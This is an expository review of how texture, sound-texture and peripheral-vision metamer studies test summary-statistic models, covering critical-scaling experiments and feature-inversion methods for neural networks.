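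The algorithm imposes the statistics on an image that starts as white noise with the target's mean and variance. It corrects one group of statistics at a time, changing the image as little as it can. Each correction disturbs the earlier ones, so the algorithm cycles through the groups repeatedly. Suppose three pixels must have a mean of 2 and no value above 3, and they start at (0, 1, 5). Clipping the last value gives (0, 1, 3), whose mean is only 1.33. Adding 0.67 to every pixel corrects the mean but raises the last one to 3.67, so the algorithm clips again. The error in the mean shrinks to a third in each round, and the pixels approach (1, 2, 3), which meets both conditions. With 710 statistics, the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, but Portilla and Simoncelli report that about 50 rounds were enough for the hundreds of textures they tried.

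A 256 by 256 greyscale image has 65,536 pixels, so by the count in the previous section, 710 statistics leave at least 64,826 directions free. The algorithm returns just one image from this huge matching set. If that image looks different from the target, the statistics are almost certainly insufficient. If it looks the same, that is weaker evidence that they are sufficient, because other images in the set might look different, and the algorithm does not sample the set uniformly. Synthesis is still a much harder test than sorting a collection of photographs, because it is designed to produce two textures that agree on every statistic but look different, and a collection is unlikely to contain such a pair.

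The removal test uses the same logic. Portilla and Simoncelli left out each of the four groups in turn, synthesised again and found textures that had worked with the full set but now failed. The other three groups therefore cannot replace the missing one. The test does not show that the visual system computes these particular averages, and Portilla and Simoncelli concede that a different set might do as well or better. They built the list by looking at failures and adding statistics that captured the missing features, and they judged the results informally by eye.

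Julesz built a pair of textures with identical third-order statistics, and the full model reproduces the appearance of both. The two textures differ most in their magnitude correlations. But the model bends bars into curves when they point in many directions, and it leaves most ellipses open. Given a photograph of a face, it produces convincing local detail in a jumbled arrangement.

### Gram matrices of network features

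Portilla and Simoncelli chose their filters and statistics by hand. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, took the filters from VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and used only one kind of statistic. In such a network, a layer applies each of its filters at every position of the image. The responses of one filter across all positions form a feature map. If *F*ᵢₖ is the response of filter *i* at position *k*, the Gram matrix has the entries

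*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ*F*ⱼₖ.

Each entry is the sum of the position-by-position products of two feature maps. Dividing by the number of positions would make it an average. The table gives the matrix for two feature maps with four positions each. *G*₂₁ always equals *G*₁₂, so three numbers are enough to specify the matrix.

| Case | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | *G*₁₁ | *G*₁₂ | *G*₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
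| Target | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Both maps rearranged together | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 3, 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Only map 2 rearranged | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

For the target, *G*₁₂ is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 2. The Gram matrix records which features occur together but not where, so moving both maps in the same way leaves it unchanged. In the last row, the strong response of feature 2 falls where feature 1 is also active, so *G*₁₂ rises to 3.

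Gatys and colleagues start from white noise and use gradient descent to reduce the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the new image and the target, summed over several layers. Matching only the lowest layer produces an image with little more structure than noise. When they matched all the layers up to the fourth pooling layer, they judged many of the synthesized natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, and better than Portilla and Simoncelli's results for the same targets. The method still failed on very regular structures such as brick walls.

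This version of the model matches about 852,000 numbers, far more than the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, so the count of statistics no longer guarantees any free directions. But many of the numbers must be redundant, because Gatys and colleagues cut them to about 10,000 with little loss of quality. The statistics also retain a little information about position. A yellow box near the bottom left of one source image reappeared near the bottom left of the synthetic ones. Gatys and colleagues traced this to features that respond strongly only along the edges of the image, probably because the network pads its input there with zeros. The border plays a similar role in Chubb and Yellott's proof.

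It is less clear how much the training contributes. Synthesis failed when Gatys and colleagues gave VGG-19 random weights, and they concluded that learned features are crucial. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) disputes this. It synthesises textures with untrained networks and suggests that the earlier search may have stopped too soon. If so, the failure is not evidence against random features, because the search never matched them. To avoid stopping early, the 2016 paper multiplies the loss by ten million, so that small gradients do not end the search.

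Gatys and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to name objects from the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. Its top five guesses included the right label for 87.7 per cent of images, compared with 88.6 per cent for the full network. VGG-19's final layers could therefore label these photographs almost as well using only which features occur together, without their positions, even though synthesis from an object photograph scrambles its overall layout. The result does not prove that those layers actually ignore layout.

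Matching Gram matrices can produce good synthetic textures even if the Gram matrix is not a good measure of how similar two textures look. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, computed Gram matrices for 5,640 texture photographs, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "scaly". For each of 12 networks, they grouped the photographs into 47 clusters by the distance between Gram matrices. Knowing a photograph's cluster gave at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify its class. Networks that scored higher on Brain-Score, a benchmark of similarity to primate vision, did no better.

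Both findings have limits. The classes are defined by words such as "striped", and two striped fabrics can look very different, so even a perfect model of appearance might not recover the classes. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

### Sound textures

In *Sound Texture Perception via Statistics of the Auditory Periphery*, McDermott and Simoncelli (2011) adapted the visual method to sounds such as rain, fire and applause, which are textures in time. Their model has 30 filters that split a sound into frequency channels, imitating the cochlea, the organ of the inner ear that separates frequencies. It extracts each channel's envelope, the slow rise and fall of its loudness, and compresses it as the ear does. A second set of 20 filters then measures how quickly each envelope fluctuates.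 The model keeps 1,515 time averages of these responses, which describe the distribution of each envelope, the speed of its fluctuations and the correlations between channels.

McDermott and Simoncelli measured the averages in 7-second recordings of 168 textures. For each texture, they changed white noise step by step until it had the same averages. The new sound usually lasted 5 seconds at 20,000 samples per second, so 1,515 statistics constrained 100,000 numbers. They accepted a result if its average signal-to-noise ratio was at least 20 decibels, a relative error of about 10 per cent.

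In the first experiment, listeners heard a 4-second excerpt and chose its name from five options. They did poorly when the synthetic sound matched only the power in each frequency channel. They improved as McDermott and Simoncelli added more groups of statistics, and with the full set they did almost as well as with the original recordings. An intermediate condition matched the distribution of each envelope but no correlations between channels. Most of the resulting sounds resembled water, and listeners were best at identifying those made from water recordings. Using four times as many cochlear filters did not significantly improve identification in this condition, and neither did matching the complete histogram of each envelope, because the missing information was in the relations between responses, as in the visual model.

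The second experiment used listeners instead of informal inspection to test the effect of removing statistics. They heard an original sound and two synthetic versions, one made with all the statistics and one with a group left out, and judged which was closer to the original. For every group, they chose the full version more often than chance. The third experiment kept the number of statistics the same but made parts of the model less like the ear, such as by spacing its filters evenly in frequency. Listeners again preferred the sounds made with the original model, so its success does not come just from matching a large number of averages.

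Finally, listeners rated the realism of a synthetic version of each texture from 1 to 7. In McDermott and Simoncelli's full list, 121 of the 168 sounds average above 4. Insects in a swamp and heavy rain scored highest, at 6.57. Sixteen sounds average below 2, and most of them involve pitch, rhythm or reverberation. Church bells scored 1.37 and a person speaking English 1.20. These sounds match their originals on all the model's averages as closely as the realistic ones do, so listeners must be using information that the averages don't include. McDermott and Simoncelli suggest that capturing rhythm may require another stage of filtering, and *Cascaded Amplitude Modulations in Sound Texture Perception* later extended the model's treatment of fluctuations in loudness. Other researchers have compared the brain's responses to natural and synthetic sounds instead of asking listeners.

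Realistic synthesis shows that averages are enough to recreate many textures, but not that listeners retain only averages. McDermott, Schemitsch and Simoncelli tested this in *Summary statistics in auditory perception* (2013), using a prediction specific to averaging. The averages of two excerpts from the same texture differ by chance when the excerpts are short, and converge as the excerpts get longer. If listeners keep only averages, they should find longer excerpts of the same texture harder to tell apart, even though longer excerpts contain more information.

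On each trial, listeners heard three sounds, two identical and one a different excerpt of the same texture, and had to pick the odd one out. They did well with short excerpts and worse with long ones. When the odd one out came from a different texture, they did better as the excerpts got longer. Listeners still did well with short excerpts separated by long silences, so the longer delay between the details being compared does not explain the decline for excerpts of the same texture.

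The effect depends on how dense the sound is. McDermott and colleagues repeated the test with recordings of 1, 7, 29 or 115 people speaking German, played to listeners who did not know the language. As the excerpts got longer, performance improved for a single speaker but fell for mixtures, and it fell more when there were more voices. Matching averages is therefore a reasonable model of what people retain from a crowd's babble, but not from a single voice, which the synthesis also reproduced worst.

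## Peripheral vision and the size of the regions averaged over

Averages taken over a whole photograph lose its layout, so a face generated from them has its parts jumbled. People looking at a scene see its layout, but they see less detail farther from the point they are looking at. Vision is sharpest in the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina. Researchers measure distance from the centre of gaze, called eccentricity, in degrees of visual angle. The width of a thumb held at arm's length covers about two degrees.

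Besides blur, peripheral vision is subject to crowding, in which a letter that is easy to identify on its own becomes hard to identify when other letters surround it. Bouma's law, a rule of thumb, says that neighbours interfere when they are within about half the letter's eccentricity, which is its distance from the centre of gaze. A letter at 10 degrees is therefore affected by neighbours up to about 5 degrees away. Broderick and colleagues trace one explanation to a 1976 essay by Jerome Lettvin, who suggested that peripheral vision averages features together whether or not the observer wants it to.

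### Regions that grow with eccentricity

Pooling models implement this suggestion by covering the image with overlapping regions, tiny near the centre of gaze and larger further out, and averaging some feature within each region. The feature can be brightness, contrast at each orientation, or the full list of texture statistics that Portilla and Simoncelli used.

A single number sets the size of all the regions: the scaling, which is a region's diameter divided by the eccentricity of its centre. With a scaling of 0.1, a region 10 degrees out is 1 degree across and a region 20 degrees out is 2 degrees across. With a scaling of 0.5, regions at those eccentricities are 5 and 10 degrees across. Doubling the scaling leaves about a quarter as many regions, and so about a quarter as many averages to match.

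As the scaling approaches zero, the regions shrink to single pixels and only the target matches. With larger scaling, more images match, including some that look nothing like the target. Critical scaling is the largest value at which people who keep their eyes on the centre still can't tell the model's metamers apart. If they move their eyes, they can easily see the distortions.

Receptive fields, the parts of the visual field to which individual visual neurons respond, also grow with eccentricity, and they grow faster in later areas of the visual cortex. Combined data from ten studies of monkeys give a scaling of about 0.21 in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), 0.46 in V2 (the next one) and 0.84 in V4 (further along). A critical scaling measured in people might therefore show which area discards the information.

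### Estimating critical scaling

To estimate critical scaling, researchers make metamers at several scalings, show them briefly in pairs, and record how often observers can tell them apart. They then fit a curve to the results and look for the scaling at which accuracy rises above chance.

The shape of the curve comes from a simplified case. Suppose the visual system averages random, unrelated pixel values in blocks of *r* pixels, while the model matches averages over larger blocks of *m* pixels. If the pixel values have variance σ², the average of a small block has variance σ²/*r*. Of this, σ²/*m* comes from the average of the large block, which is the same in both images. Only the remainder can differ between them:

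σ²/*r* − σ²/*m* = (σ²/*r*)(1 − *r*/*m*).

The area of a region grows with the square of its diameter, so *r*/*m* becomes *s*ᶜ²/*s*², where *s* is the scaling of the model and *s*ᶜ is the critical scaling. The result is

*d′* = α(1 − *s*ᶜ²/*s*²) if *s* is greater than *s*ᶜ, and *d′* = 0 otherwise.

Here *d′* measures how distinguishable the images are relative to the noise in the observer's visual system, and α is the value *d′* approaches as the regions become very large. For a task with two possible answers, Broderick and colleagues take a *d′* of 0 to mean 50 per cent correct answers, 2 to mean 79 per cent and 4 to mean 98 per cent. At twice the critical scaling, *d′* is three quarters of α.

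A more attentive observer, or one who sees the images for longer, can have a higher α but the same *s*ᶜ. The metamer argument makes a prediction only about *s*ᶜ. Like colour matching, it gives no scale for the size of visible differences.

### A critical scaling near one half

In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli used this method to look for the brain area responsible for texture-like averaging. Their model passes the image through oriented filters resembling V1 neurons, then averages products of the filters' responses within each region. These averages are essentially Portilla and Simoncelli's texture statistics, computed locally. For comparison, they built a simpler model that averages only each filter's energy (its squared response).

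The experiment used four photographs and, for the full model, three metamers of each at six scalings, synthesised from white noise. Synthesising one image at a scaling of 0.5 took 6 to 8 hours, and the whole set took about a month. On each trial, an observer saw two different metamers of the same photograph, then one of them again, and had to say which one was repeated. Each image filled a circle 26 degrees across and stayed on the screen for a fifth of a second, which leaves little time to move the eyes. Four observers took part, two with an eye tracker.

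The critical scaling was 0.48 for the full model and 0.26 for the simpler one. These values are close to the receptive-field scalings of V2 and V1 respectively, so Freeman and Simoncelli concluded that the visual system loses this information in V2. They illustrate the method with two metamers made at a larger scaling, at which observers answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. Even these should look nearly identical to someone who keeps looking at the centre, although a woman's face in the original photograph has blended into the spray of a fountain.

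Two control experiments supported the idea that critical scaling reflects a fixed property of the visual system. Observers did better overall when the images stayed on for twice as long, and when an arrow pointed to the part of the image that differed most, but critical scaling did not change significantly in either case. Freeman and Simoncelli also tested crowding. Five observers tried to identify the middle of three letters in peripheral vision, then looked directly at metamers of similar letter triplets. With a scaling of 0.5, they identified about as many letters as in the periphery. They did better with 0.4 and worse with 0.6.

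The case for V2 nevertheless depends on comparing a number from human behaviour with one from single neurons in monkeys, and estimates of receptive-field size vary with the stimuli and methods used. It also depends on 0.48 being right for human vision, but the observers in the metamer experiment never saw the original photographs.

### Why two syntheses can look alike when neither looks like the original

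Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, use white noise to illustrate how showing people only syntheses, without the original photograph, can produce a trivial result. If a model keeps only the mean and contrast of a whole photograph, a search that starts from white noise can satisfy the model by adjusting the noise's mean and contrast, so it returns white noise. A second search, starting from different noise, also returns white noise. People find the two results hard to tell apart even though they differ at almost every pixel, but anyone can tell either of them from a photograph of a street.

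An experimenter who showed only the two noise images would wrongly conclude that people see nothing beyond mean and contrast. The model's matching set contains the photograph, both noise images and a vast number of other pictures, which people would sort into many groups that look different. Searches that start from noise keep ending in the same group, which does not include the photograph, so the experimenter would have sampled only that group.

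If observers confuse images only because the visual system has discarded the difference, two synthesized images that both look identical to the original also look identical to each other. Comparing synthesized images with each other therefore cannot give a lower critical scaling than comparing them with the original. Noise in the observer complicates this, because two differences that are each too small to see could add up to a visible one. In their replies to reviewers, Broderick and colleagues report that they know of no metamer study of a pooling model in which comparing synthesized images with each other gave the lower critical scaling.

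### Comparing syntheses with the original

Wallis and colleagues ran the missing comparison with Freeman and Simoncelli's own code. They used 20 photographs, of which ten were "scene-like", with faces, buildings, text or long edges, and ten were "texture-like", with large areas of grass, leaves, gravel or fur. In each trial, eight observers saw three images one after another, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The trial ended if an eye tracker detected that the observer's gaze had moved more than 1.5 degrees from the centre.

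| Comparison | Scene-like images | Texture-like images |
|---|---|---|
| Original and synthesis | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) | 0.36 (0.29 to 0.43) |
| Two syntheses | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.50) |

The brackets give 95 per cent credible intervals. At a scaling of 0.5, every observer distinguished the originals from the synthesized images well above chance, so the model does not produce metamers of natural photographs at the scaling of V2.

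The figure of 0.22 may even be too high. It is extrapolated from larger scalings, because the smallest that Wallis and colleagues could synthesise was 0.25, which took about 35 hours per image. Observers could still distinguish those syntheses from the scene-like originals. For the two hardest photographs the fit gave about 0.14, but they caution that this number came largely from the statistical model, which pulls the estimates for individual images towards that of the group, and that the true values may be lower.

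They argue that the smallest value across images is the one that counts. If the visual system averages over the same regions whatever the picture, a model with those regions must produce metamers of every picture. A photograph of gravel may still yield metamers with much larger regions because it contains little that averaging would destroy. On this reasoning, the regions must be at least as small as V1 receptive fields, and perhaps as small as those of cells in the retina. The model would then preserve nearly everything the eye passes on, and would reveal little about what the cortex discards.

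The change of comparison does not explain the whole drop from 0.48, because Wallis and colleagues found lower values even when they compared two syntheses, as Freeman and Simoncelli had done. These estimates are uncertain because the observers never became very good at the task. Wallis and colleagues suggest that observers who saw 20 photographs instead of four had less chance to learn what the distortions looked like.

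*Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* shows a larger effect of which images are compared. Deza, Jonnalagadda and Eckstein (2017) used a network that makes a metamer in about a second, without gradient descent, by mixing texture-like noise into the features of each region. Three observers judged syntheses of ten images while an eye tracker monitored their gaze. Critical scaling was 0.51 when they compared two syntheses and about 0.25 when they compared a synthesis with the reference image. The 0.51 figure is not fully independent support for Freeman and Simoncelli's result, because Deza and colleagues had tuned the amount of distortion to match that in Freeman and Simoncelli's metamers. The gap between the two comparisons is more informative, since both used the same tuned model.

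### Does the content of the image matter?

If peripheral vision reduces everything to these texture statistics, it should treat a street sign the same way as a patch of grass, and the scrambled sign should look like the original. Wallis and colleagues therefore regard the difference between 0.22 and 0.36 as evidence against the model's account of vision, even though a texture model might be expected to work better on textures.

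Poor synthesis could also explain this difference, because the search left a larger mismatch for the scene-like images. Wallis and colleagues removed the four worst-matched images, all of them scene-like, which made the average mismatch similar in the two groups. Critical scaling was then 0.24 for scene-like images and still 0.36 for texture-like ones. The sorting of the images is another possible problem, because it was based partly on how hard they had been in a pilot experiment, although that experiment used a different model.

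A second experiment avoided this kind of selection. Wallis and colleagues replaced a circular patch, centred 6 degrees from the centre of gaze, with a synthetic texture made by Gatys and colleagues' method. One author had judged by eye whether the patches in 389 photographs were scene-like or texture-like, and five other people agreed with 88.6 per cent of the choices on average. Four observers easily detected the three larger sizes of replaced patch when the original was scene-like, but they performed close to chance when it was texture-like, even when the patch had a radius of almost 5 degrees and nearly reached the centre of gaze.

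Wallis and colleagues suspect that the model lacks segmentation, the process by which vision separates objects from each other and from their background. A model with segmentation could average across a lawn but stop at the edge of a sign. They counted the places in their 20 photographs where edges meet in the shape of a T or an L. Images with more of these junctions tended to have lower critical scalings, with correlations of −0.54 for T-junctions and −0.63 for L-junctions. This evidence is tentative, because they formed the hypothesis after seeing the results and had only 20 images.

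The regions might also be the right size but the statistics averaged over them wrong. Wallis and colleagues tried averaging features from VGG-19, the object-recognition network used in the texture work, but people could still tell scene-like originals from the syntheses. They acknowledge that some untested set of statistics might work at the scaling of V2.

### Changing the starting image

Broderick, Simoncelli and colleagues used two simple models to separate the effects of the feature averaged, the images compared and the starting image. Their luminance model averages only brightness. Their energy model also averages the squared filter responses at four orientations and six scales, giving 25 numbers per region, including average brightness. This model keeps the amount of contrast at each orientation and scale but loses the exact alignment that makes a sharp edge, so its metamers look cloudy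 in the periphery.

The experiment used 20 photographs on a display of 53.6 by 42.2 degrees, more than four times the area of Freeman and Simoncelli's circular images. A vertical bar divided the image in half. After a short blank, the image returned with one half changed, and the observer reported which half it was. Eight observers each completed 12,960 trials. Synthesising one luminance metamer took 14 days for the smallest regions.

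| Model | Comparison | Starting image | Critical scaling | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | Original and synthesis | White noise | 0.017 | 8 |
| Luminance | Two syntheses | White noise | None found | 1 |
| Energy | Original and synthesis | White noise | 0.065 | 8 |
| Energy | Original and synthesis | Another photograph | 0.068 | 1 |
| Energy | Two syntheses | Another photograph | 0.114 | 1 |
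| Energy | Two syntheses | White noise | 0.252 | 8 |

For the energy model, comparing two images synthesized from white noise gave a critical scaling of 0.252, almost four times the 0.065 found when comparing a synthesized image with the original. The number of averages the model computes is 2.6 per cent of the number of pixels at 0.252 and 34.7 per cent at 0.065. Both percentages are too high because the regions overlap, but they suggest that the choice of comparison changes the estimate of how much information people retain by a factor of about 13.

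The value of 0.252 is close to the 0.26 that Freeman and Simoncelli had measured for their simpler model and linked to V1. When observers could see the original, the corresponding value was only about a third of V1's receptive-field scaling. The apparent match to V1 had been a check on the whole method, so the lower value also weakens the inference to V2. When Broderick and colleagues revised their paper, they removed the comparison with physiological measurements and explained that they did not intend their models to locate a representation in the brain.

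The luminance model resembles the white-noise example. It does not constrain fine detail within a region, so its metamers keep the graininess of the noise they started from. Only one observer compared two of these metamers with each other, and performed at chance at every scaling tested, up to regions one and a half times as wide as their distance from the centre of gaze. At that largest scaling, the metamers were easy to tell from the original.

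Pairs of energy metamers were easier to distinguish when the search started from another photograph instead of noise. This is because, as with the toy unit, the search leaves the starting content alone wherever the model is insensitive to it. Traces of the lines between tiles survived in one metamer and remnants of power lines in another, and the observer could use them even in peripheral vision. Noise also leaves traces, but people have trouble telling one sample of noise from another. When the observer compared a metamer with the original, the starting image made almost no difference, because the structure missing from the metamer was already enough to tell them apart.

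All the results with photographs as starting images come from one observer, who was also an author. The drop from 0.252 to 0.114 therefore compares an average of eight people with one person. This observer's own data show the same ordering, but the exact value of 0.114 is less certain. Broderick and colleagues note that the observer's critical scaling was typical of the group in the conditions everyone completed, and they expect the pattern to hold for others.

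### The disagreement about image content

Unlike Wallis and colleagues, Broderick and colleagues found that critical scaling varied little between photographs. However, α, the level that performance approaches with large regions, did vary. Observers comparing the energy model's images with the original never exceeded 60 per cent correct for a photograph of a llama, much of which is soft and cloud-like. A view of New York, full of sharp vertical and horizontal edges, was the easiest.

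Differences in α can be hard to separate from differences in critical scaling. Two images could both have a critical scaling of 0.2, with α equal to 5 for one and 1 for the other. At a scaling of 0.25, the formula gives *d′* values of 1.8 and 0.36, which correspond to 75 and 51 per cent correct. The second image would seem to be a metamer at 0.25 unless the experimenter ran several thousand trials. Wallis and colleagues had a median of four responses per observer for each image at each scaling, compared with 36 in the later study, so some of the difference they found between scenes and textures could be a difference in α instead.

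The two studies also averaged different features. Matching texture statistics might stop producing metamers at different region sizes for different photographs, while matching only energy stops producing them at about the same size for all photographs. The results do not directly contradict each other, and the later study does not overturn the local-distortion experiment, which never estimated a critical scaling. The disagreement matters little for the claim about V2, because even the texture-like images gave a critical scaling below 0.46 when observers saw the original.

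### Objections from the reviewers

The most serious complaint about the experiment was that nobody tracked the observers' eyes. In the first round of review, one reviewer of Broderick and colleagues' paper objected that a display of a fifth of a second limits eye movements during a trial but does not ensure that observers are looking at the centre when it starts. Broderick and colleagues replied that all eight observers were experienced in peripheral-vision experiments, that the bar in the middle made small errors in where they looked harmless, and that anyone who habitually looked elsewhere would have stood out in the data. In an early revision they called eye tracking unnecessary, but the reviewer rejected this, and in the final version they described its absence as a limitation.

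An observer who looked away from the centre would see some of the large, heavily distorted regions with sharper vision, which would make the images easier to tell apart and lower the estimate. The values of 0.017 and 0.065 could therefore be somewhat too low. But such eye movements would not obviously explain a fourfold gap between two comparisons made by the same people, and the studies that did use eye trackers on every observer also found lower values for comparisons with originals.

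The same reviewer asked for syntheses started from pink noise, which has less fine detail than white noise and is closer to natural images in this way. Broderick and colleagues had made a few and found fewer visible artefacts, but they collected no data with them. They replied that artefacts were useful because they were looking for the lowest critical scaling, and a metamer that starts out closer to a natural image is harder to tell from the original, so it would give a higher value. They added that pink noise would be better for a device that saves computing power by rendering less detail away from the centre of gaze, because the result needs to look like the original.

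People may confuse two samples of white noise because they cannot see the difference or because they cannot remember it. The task requires observers to remember the first image across a blank interval, and people can distinguish small patches of coarse noise. According to the final paper, the difficulty may arise anywhere from early vision to memory. A high critical scaling from comparing two syntheses might therefore partly measure how well people remember meaningless detail, which is another reason to distrust it.

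The other reviewer worried that the paper mixed up two ways of failing to see a difference. Colour metamers would match even for an observer with no noise, whereas two nearly identical greys may look the same only because the difference is too small for a noisy visual system to detect. Broderick and colleagues accepted the distinction but replied that their pairs always differed greatly in their pixels. This makes it more plausible that the pairs match in the way colour metamers do, but does not prove it, because a large difference in pixels can still produce only a small difference in the visual system's responses. Both reviewers later wrote that the revisions had dealt with their concerns.

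### Choosing the comparison and the starting image

A test of whether a model keeps everything that people see has to include the original. If people can tell two syntheses apart, the model discards too much, but if the syntheses look alike, that is only weak evidence that the model keeps enough. This evidence is weakest for simple models. Comparing syntheses with each other never exposed a failure of the luminance model, and it inflated the energy model's critical scaling about fourfold. For texture statistics, Wallis and colleagues found only a modest difference between comparing syntheses with each other and comparing them with the original.

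The starting image determines which members of the matching set observers see. One pair that people can distinguish is enough to show that a scaling is too large, so it makes sense to try starting images that are likely to leave visible traces and to take the lowest critical scaling that any of them gives. Even that value may be too high, because the matching set may contain an image that people would immediately see as different but that no search from noise or another photograph reached.

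## Priors that make reconstructed images look natural

An unconstrained search leaves noise in the image, which helps researchers show what a network ignores but makes it harder to see what the network has kept. When researchers use the search for the latter purpose, they call it feature inversion. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines the result of feature inversion as a set of inputs, in effect the matching set. To get one picture from this set, researchers usually add a prior, which is a term or an image generator that steers the search towards natural-looking results.

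### Penalising extreme and rough images

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, added two penalties to the matching loss. Starting from noise, they minimised

‖*A* − *A′*‖² / ‖*A*‖² + *λ*₁*N* + *λ*₂*V*.

The first term is the squared relative error. The norm penalty *N* and the total-variation penalty *V* depend only on the image, and the multipliers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set their strengths.

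*N* is the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values after the average image is subtracted. A pixel twice as far from the average adds 2⁶ = 64 times as much, so the penalty hardly affects ordinary values but limits extreme ones.

*V* compares neighbouring pixels:

*V* = Σ (*h*² + *v*²)^(*β*/2).

Here *h* is the difference between a pixel and the one to its right, and *v* is the difference between the same pixel and the one below it. The exponent *β* determines how the penalty treats edges, which can be seen in a single row of pixels.

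| Row of pixels | Change | *V* with *β* = 1 | *V* with *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | One jump of 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Four steps of 1 | 4 | 4 |

With *β* = 1, a sharp edge is penalized no more than a gradual slope. That suits photographs, but it produced spikes in the reconstructions when the stage sampled only some positions, because changing a tiny area around each position gave it the right value with the smallest penalty. With *β* = 2, the penalty for the jump is four times that for the slope. This removed the spikes but blurred the edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted the blurring and used *β* = 2.

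They inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, for 100 photographs. The table gives the remaining error at four layers, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs.

| Layer | *λ*₂ = 0.5 | *λ*₂ = 5 | *λ*₂ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| Third convolutional | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
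| Fifth convolutional | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| Final (class scores) | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

The strongest smoothness penalty harms reconstructions most in the early layers, which still represent fine detail that a smooth image cannot contain. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the strength for each layer partly by eye, using 0.5 for the early layers, 5 for the middle ones and 50 for the deepest. Their reconstructions get fuzzier with depth, but the penalty also gets 100 times stronger, so it may cause some of the fuzziness.

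Reconstructing a photograph of a flamingo from the deepest layers produced several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and scales. With a much weaker penalty, the activations still matched very closely, but the images barely resembled anything natural. The published pictures therefore look natural because of the penalty.

Smoothness penalties are useful because they leave flat areas where an unconstrained search would leave noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this to find out how much of an image a small group of units responds to. They matched only the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer, and the penalty blanked out the parts of the image that didn't contribute. In some cases the remaining area was much smaller than the area that could in theory affect the units.

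### Training a network to run backwards

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) replaced the search with a second network that predicts a photograph's pixels from the activations it produced. They trained this network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to minimise the squared error of the pixels. The best possible prediction under this measure is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the activations, weighted by how common they are. The network learns a prior from its training photographs, so nobody has to write one down. It takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

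If the activations fit many positions of an edge, the trained network averages them and predicts a smear. This blurry average of several metamers need not be a metamer itself. Suppose a stage outputs only the absolute difference between two pixels. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give 1. If they are equally common, the network predicts (0.5, 0.5), for which the stage outputs 0 instead of 1.

The clearest evidence of a learned prior comes from features that contain no colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed three older, hand-designed types of image features from greyscale photographs and trained networks to reconstruct the colour originals from them. The networks often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but they left some areas, such as people, grey and occasionally produced the wrong colour. They could only have learned these colours from the training photographs.

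Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions from AlexNet, which takes colour images as input, preserved colours and the rough positions of objects even from the last layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from those layers were sharper but had lost both. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that the deep layers are much less invariant to colour and position than one might expect.

Both results can be right, because the methods minimise different errors. Suppose changing an object from red to green alters the activations slightly but consistently. A network trained on many photographs can learn to detect that weak signal. A search that tolerates an error of several per cent in the activations can return the wrong colour, because doing so adds very little to the error. Feature inversion by search therefore tends to overstate invariance to anything the stage encodes weakly. A trained inverter, however,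 can fill in things that the stage does not encode at all, so the right colour for a patch of grass is little evidence that the stage encodes colour. The right colour for a car is better evidence, because it would be hard to guess.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's own weights on the reconstruction task. The combined system could then reconstruct the photograph almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. The layer is therefore large enough to hold the image, and the ordinary reconstructions lack detail because AlexNet was trained to classify.

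### Sampling several images for the same activations

In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), the same two researchers made the reconstructions sharper by adding a network trained to tell them from real photographs. They trained the inverter to produce images that this network would classify as real, as well as to predict the original image. The inverter still produced only one image for each set of activations, and without the blur, the uncertainty in the reconstruction was no longer visible. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) instead used a model that learned a probability distribution over images, though models of this kind worked mostly on very small images.

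Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, extended sampling to larger images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in many small steps. Their model also receives the activations of a photograph, so different starting noise gives different images for the same activations. They proposed that whatever stays the same across the samples is in the representation and whatever varies is not.

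They applied this to self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar outputs to altered copies of the same picture, such as crops or recoloured versions. These networks are trained with a small extra part on top, the projector, which researchers usually discard afterwards. Samples based on the projector's output varied a lot, while those based on the output of the main network below it, the backbone, kept even the pose and size of an animal. A simple classifier also did 8 to 10 percentage points better with the backbone's output than with the projector's. The samples suggest that most of the invariance to the alterations is in the projector, although many people had assumed that self-supervised training makes the backbone invariant.

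Bordes and colleagues also fed each sample back into the network and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their activations were to the sample's. The original photograph's mean rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four self-supervised networks and 5.65 for a network trained with labels. These ranks show that the samples' activations are closer to the original's than to those of other photographs, but not that they match the original's closely. The labelled network's worse rank also complicates a comparison in which that network appeared to constrain the image less, because some of the extra variation may be due to poorer matching by the generator.

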